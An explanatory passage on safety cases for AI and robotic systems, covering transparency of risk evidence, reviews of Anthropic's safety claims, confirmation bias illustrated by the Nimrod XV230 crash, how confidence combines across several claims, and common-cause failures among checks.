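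Publishing the evidence might increase the danger under discussion, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to see as much of it as possible and reach their own conclusions. Cotra considers companies' present safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants investigators to produce new evidence before anyone discusses auditing a safety case. The METR reviews partly support this view. Anthropic's numbered claims were clear enough for reviewers to identify which ones they doubted, but agreement that risk is "low" is not very informative because no one has specified what "low" means.

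### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, completed in 2005. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan the next year, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined the safety case, and that 40% of the listed hazards had been left open.

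Defenders of safety cases can reply that the bias would have existed without the document, which at least left a record of the open hazards. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger. Another remedy is to make reviewers write down why each claim might be false and require the team to answer them. These measures work only if the reviewer has the time and independence to challenge the team. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but is a poor substitute for an outside critic.

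A second difficulty is knowing how much confidence a finished argument deserves. If an argument needs ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. In practice, few claims come with a number. A zero-failure trial has a definite confidence level, but the claim that the hazard list is complete does not, so a figure calculated from both is still a guess. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They showed that the techniques can give implausible results and concluded that they needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

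It is better for a safety case to give numbers for the claims that have them and describe the doubts about the rest in words. This won't produce an overall score, but a regulator can still decide whether the weakest claim is strong enough for the proposed use. For example, a doubtful claim about glass doors is more acceptable in an office trial with a slow robot than in a hospital with patients on crutches.

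The most serious objection is that several pieces of evidence may share a flawed assumption. If three checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault and fail independently, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each check's failures come from one shared error, such as a faulty simulator, all three will miss it about 5% of the time, fifty times as often. A safety case with many supporting results can therefore look far stronger than it is. Anthropic's reliance on Claim 1 carries this risk, as did the three pieces of evidence about the parcel robot, none of which could reveal a missed glass door.

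Conventional safety engineering addresses this problem with common-cause analysis, which SACE assumes teams already carry out. Engineers list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, look for any that appear more than once, and then seek evidence that does not depend on them. For example, a contact sensor on the parcel robot's bumper would record a collision with a glass door even if the robot never saw the door.
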